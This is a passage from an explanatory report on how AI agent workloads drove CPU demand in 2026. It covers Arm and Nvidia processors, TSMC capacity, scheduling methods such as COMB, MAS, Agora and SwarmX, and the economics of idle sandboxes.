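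Arm also advertises more than twice the performance per rack of x86 systems. If that held for the tools agents use, one Arm rack would replace two x86 racks. But the figure comes from Arm itself, and the right comparison depends on the customer's software.

### Nvidia's Vera and the cloud companies' chips

Nvidia sells its Arm-based Vera processor alongside its GPUs and by itself. In February 2026, Nvidia announced that Meta was installing Grace, Vera's predecessor, in servers without GPUs, and that Meta might use Vera on a large scale in 2027. The companies did not say how many CPUs were involved.

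Nvidia argues that agents are too unpredictable for an operator to match different CPU designs to different tasks. It cites records of 163,594 agent sessions, over 97% of which followed a unique sequence of steps. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it promotes one CPU design for the whole fleet. Two sessions can follow different steps and still need similar CPU time, so the 97% figure doesn't by itself show that a mixed fleet would be inefficient.

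Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt were much further along, and all three companies already rent out servers with these chips. According to 凤凰网, Arm says its designs' share of servers at the largest cloud companies rose from 15% in 2024 to over 50% in 2025, and expects it to pass 60% by the end of 2026. But that share includes Nvidia's platforms, so a GPU server with a Grace or Vera host CPU raises it without adding any capacity for sandboxes.

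Arm said on its July earnings call that it had passed 1.5 billion shipped cores from Neoverse, its data centre family, with 500 million of them shipped in the previous nine months. If all 500 million had gone into 96-core server chips, that would be about 1.7 million chips a quarter, around a fifth of Jon Peddie Research's third-quarter count. The real number would be lower, because Neoverse cores also go into networking equipment. Even so, the cloud companies' chips were clearly a far larger source of extra CPUs in 2026 than Arm's own processor.

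A hospital can't buy a Graviton server for its own building, since Amazon only rents them out. But it benefits indirectly when a cloud company uses its own chips, because that leaves more Xeons and EPYCs for other buyers.

### Competition for TSMC's factories

TSMC makes the Arm AGI CPU, Vera and the latest Graviton and Cobalt processors on its 3-nanometre process. AMD uses the same process family for some of its Turin chips. Wang (2026) reported in *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion* that Arm's move into finished chips had put it in direct competition for wafers and memory.

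Whether an extra Arm processor eases the shortage depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made:

| The wafer would have gone to | Effect of making Arm server CPUs instead |
|---|---|
| AMD's Turin | One server CPU replaces another |
| An AI GPU | More CPUs, fewer GPUs |
| A phone chip | More CPUs, fewer phones |

The option in the last row may have helped the most in 2026. 凤凰网 reported that high memory prices were hurting the smartphone market, which could have freed some advanced wafers. AMD's Venice, made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, competes less directly for those wafers, but it also needs substrates.

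Arm chips can also help buyers when Intel's own factories are the bottleneck. If a cloud company orders Graviton chips, which TSMC makes, instead of Xeons, other buyers can get those Xeons, even if TSMC has to make fewer chips of another kind. Companies whose software already runs on both Arm and x86 benefit most.

### Overlapping CPU and GPU work

Raj and colleagues also tested two ways to schedule agents' work on existing machines. The first addresses the idle time that occurs when a large batch of requests starts together. All the tools compete for the CPU while the GPU is idle, and then all the requests move to the GPU while the CPU is idle.

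Their method, called COMB, works in three steps:

1. Split the batch into smaller ones, each with about one or two requests per CPU core.
2. Run the first small batch's tools on the CPU.
3. When those tools finish, send their results to the model on the GPU, and run the second batch's tools at the same time.

Suppose 128 requests arrive together. The CPU needs 20 seconds to run the tools for all of them, or 10 seconds for half. The GPU needs 10 seconds for all 128 requests, or 5 seconds for half.

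| Method | First 64 requests finish | Last 64 requests finish |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 128 | 30 s | 30 s |
| Two batches, one after the other | 15 s | 30 s |
| Two overlapping batches | 15 s | 25 s |

In this invented example, splitting the batch costs nothing. Real processors are often somewhat more efficient with larger batches, so the researchers first calculate

r = requests per second with 128 at once ÷ requests per second with 64 at once

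When r is close to 1, the larger batch brings no benefit and splitting it works well, but splitting is ineffective when r is above 1.5. On the Grace machine, r was 1.05 for the web-search agent and 1.15 for the coding agent.

The web-search agent gained most. Splitting made its median request 1.65 times as fast, and overlapping raised that to about 1.7. But the slowest requests suffered. The time by which 90% of them had finished was still about 11% longer than with one large batch. (The team used saved web pages for this test, so it left out the network delays that a real agent would face.)

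For the coding agent, splitting alone lengthened that 90% mark by 39% on the Xeon machine and 45% on the Grace one. Overlapping brought the Xeon figure back to roughly its original level. An operator therefore has to decide whether speeding up typical requests justifies delaying the slowest ones further.

When requests arrive continuously, the operator can get a similar effect by limiting how many run at once. With 13 web-search requests arriving per second, a limit of 64 instead of 256 raised the Grace machine's throughput by a factor of 1.7 and cut median latency, including time in the queue, by a factor of 1.6. A limit of 48 made the queue much longer.

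This throughput result is more relevant to the shortage than the faster median. If it applied to a whole service, the operator could handle the same requests with about 41% fewer machines. But the baseline system let up to 256 requests run on 72 cores because its designers had set the limit to suit the GPU. A service that already limits its CPU work would save less.

### Separating CPU-heavy and GPU-heavy requests

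The second method, Mixed Agentic Scheduling (MAS), is for services that handle both tool-heavy requests and plain model requests. In a single first-come, first-served queue, a burst of one type can fill every slot. A request that needs only the GPU may then wait behind dozens that mainly need the CPU.

Raj and colleagues divided 224 slots into three groups: 64 for CPU-heavy requests, 128 for GPU-heavy requests and 32 that either type could use. A new request takes a slot reserved for its type if one is free, or a shared slot if not, and waits if neither is available. The reserved slots prevent the more common type from crowding out the other, and the shared slots allow for some variation in the mix of requests.

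| Machine | Less common type (a quarter of requests) | Reduction in its median latency |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon | GPU-heavy | Up to 2.37 times |
| Grace | GPU-heavy | Up to 1.82 times |
| Grace | CPU-heavy | Up to 2.09 times |

On the Xeon machine, the CPU-heavy majority took about as long as before. The minority finished sooner because MAS removed an unnecessary wait, but the tools still needed the same amount of CPU work. MAS could therefore let an operator postpone buying servers if the purchase was meant to help users who were waiting too long. It would do little for an operator whose cores were already fully busy.

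### Agora and SwarmX

Agora is a server design from Jirong Yang and colleagues, the Microsoft and Texas researchers who recorded the quiet periods and sudden peaks in agents' CPU use. It runs other jobs, such as data processing that can wait, on idle cores and protects the agents from delays when their tools need those cores back. It also keeps separate pools of cores for scheduling requests, coordinating agents and running tools.

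According to Network World, Agora raised CPU utilisation by about 30%. When the agents were lightly loaded, other work running alongside them reached about 95% of its standalone speed. Agora also freed about a third of the GPUs by putting more agents on each one and loading the next agent's data in advance.

The 30% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If 1,000 servers were 20% busy, the first would take them to 26% and the second to 50%. If the extra jobs would otherwise run on servers that are 60% busy, the operator would avoid buying 100 servers in the first case and 500 in the second.

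Adiletta and colleagues point out that those savings depend on having other useful work to run. A large cloud company has plenty of jobs that can wait for a free core, but a small firm that runs only agents may not. The researchers also note that using spare cores this way doesn't make the agents' own tools faster.

Yeqi Huang and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and the Chinese technology company Tencent developed SwarmX, in which a small AI model reads each request and predicts how long it might take. The model predicts a range of times because two requests with the same average can have very different risks of running for minutes. One part of SwarmX uses these ranges to choose a queue for the request, and another decides how many copies of each model to run.

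For a model with 8 billion parameters, the predictor has 35 million and takes about 30 milliseconds on a CPU. The request itself may take from under a second to a couple of minutes, so the predictor usually adds little to the total time.

| Work | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with two models | Test system with 128 GPUs | Median latency 41% lower than with Ray, a common scheduler |
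| Research agent | Test system with 128 GPUs | 95th-percentile latency 61.5% lower than with Ray |
| Analysis of video and other media | 880 GPUs in production | About twice the throughput at the same latency target |
| Reading text in video | Tens of thousands of CPU cores in production | Median latency 60% lower |
| Converting video between formats | Over a million CPU cores in production | 99th-percentile latency 44–52% lower |

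The best-known figure, from a million CPU cores, is for a video-conversion service that *SwarmX* describes as "not AI-native". The coding and research agents ran instead on the much smaller test system. The size of Tencent's CPU cluster is therefore poor evidence of how many CPUs agents need, and its ratio of roughly 1,000 cores per GPU could mostly reflect video work.

The team also tried SwarmX on agents' tool calls and reported consistent gains, but gave no figures. It didn't measure how many fewer CPUs an operator could use. Doubling the throughput of 880 GPUs might even increase CPU demand if the same method let an agent service complete twice as many tasks.

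### How much idle capacity can operators recover?

Sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in controlled tests with two open-source agents, the CPU was idle more than 80% of the time and memory more than 50%. During tool calls, the idle share of both fell below 20%. Records from more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform also showed low use with sharp peaks. Two of the researchers work for AMD, which has little to gain from showing that agents need fewer processors.

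Idle sandboxes don't necessarily mean idle servers, because an operator can place many sandboxes on one machine. Suppose each agent uses four cores for 5% of the time and none for the rest. If agents start their tools independently, the number of cores that will almost always be enough is roughly

cores = 4 × N × 0.05 + 3 × 4 × √(N × 0.05 × 0.95)

where N is the number of agents. The first part is their average use and the second is a margin for bursts (three standard deviations).

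| Agents | Cores if each reserves four | Cores if they share | Average use when shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 46 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 283 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 2,262 | 88% |

Sharing saves many cores in this example, and larger services need a proportionally smaller margin. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a sandbox instead keeps a fixed share of resources throughout a task, whatever the agent is doing. Some of the demand for CPUs in 2026 could therefore reflect the way operators divided their servers as much as the amount of computing the agents did.

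Real services can't recover all of this. Many agents are busy at the same time when thousands of office workers start them at nine in the morning. Memory is also harder to share than processor time, because an idle sandbox has to keep its files and running programs ready. Packing more sandboxes onto each CPU therefore means buying more memory, which was also scarce.

Customers also need protection from one another. Agents run code that nobody has checked, so cloud companies put them in separate virtual machines and may avoid letting two customers use the same core at once. This leaves some cores idle even when another customer could use them. Separate cores can also improve speed. Adiletta and colleagues found that agents with their own cores finished sooner than agents sharing a pool.

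An operator can instead save a sandbox's state to storage and shut it down between tool calls. Park and colleagues calculated the cost from Amazon's prices for small virtual machines:

| | Cost of keeping the sandbox running throughout = $100 |
|---|---|
| Running it only during tool calls | $35 |
| Saving and restoring it each time | $455 |
| Total | $490 |

Saving and restoring the sandbox cuts the cost of running it by 65%, but the charges for doing so raise the customer's total to 4.9 times the original price. This explains why a customer would leave an idle sandbox running, though customer prices don't show exactly how many fewer processors Amazon could use.

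*ComputeWise* (2026) cites a test in which median CPU use stayed below 30% under every scheduling policy, even while tasks were waiting, so more processors would not necessarily have shortened the queue. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports that in the records of three commercial services, agents in different sessions often made the same tool requests. A service could save processor time by storing and reusing the answer to a common search, though it would still have to rerun tests after an agent changed the code.

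Operators also have a good reason to keep some CPUs idle. A shortage of CPU time can leave GPUs waiting, and *Ready Cohorts* (2026) cites measurements showing that adding CPU cores can be the economical fix. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and 50 extra cores cost $3,000. If those cores let the GPU do more than 10% more work, they add capacity for less money than buying more GPUs would, even if they sit idle most of the day.

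More efficient software may lead people to run more agents, which would offset some of the CPU savings. Suppose a new scheduler halves the CPU capacity an agent service needs for each task, and CPUs account for a fifth of the task's cost. The task becomes 10% cheaper. If each 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.5%, people run 17% more tasks, but the service still needs 41% fewer CPUs than before.

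During a shortage, the savings could disappear much faster. A cloud company with customers waiting for servers can rent out every core it frees, so it has little reason to cancel its processor orders. Better scheduling would then let more agents run in 2026, but orders for Intel and AMD processors would fall only once the waiting customers had enough capacity.
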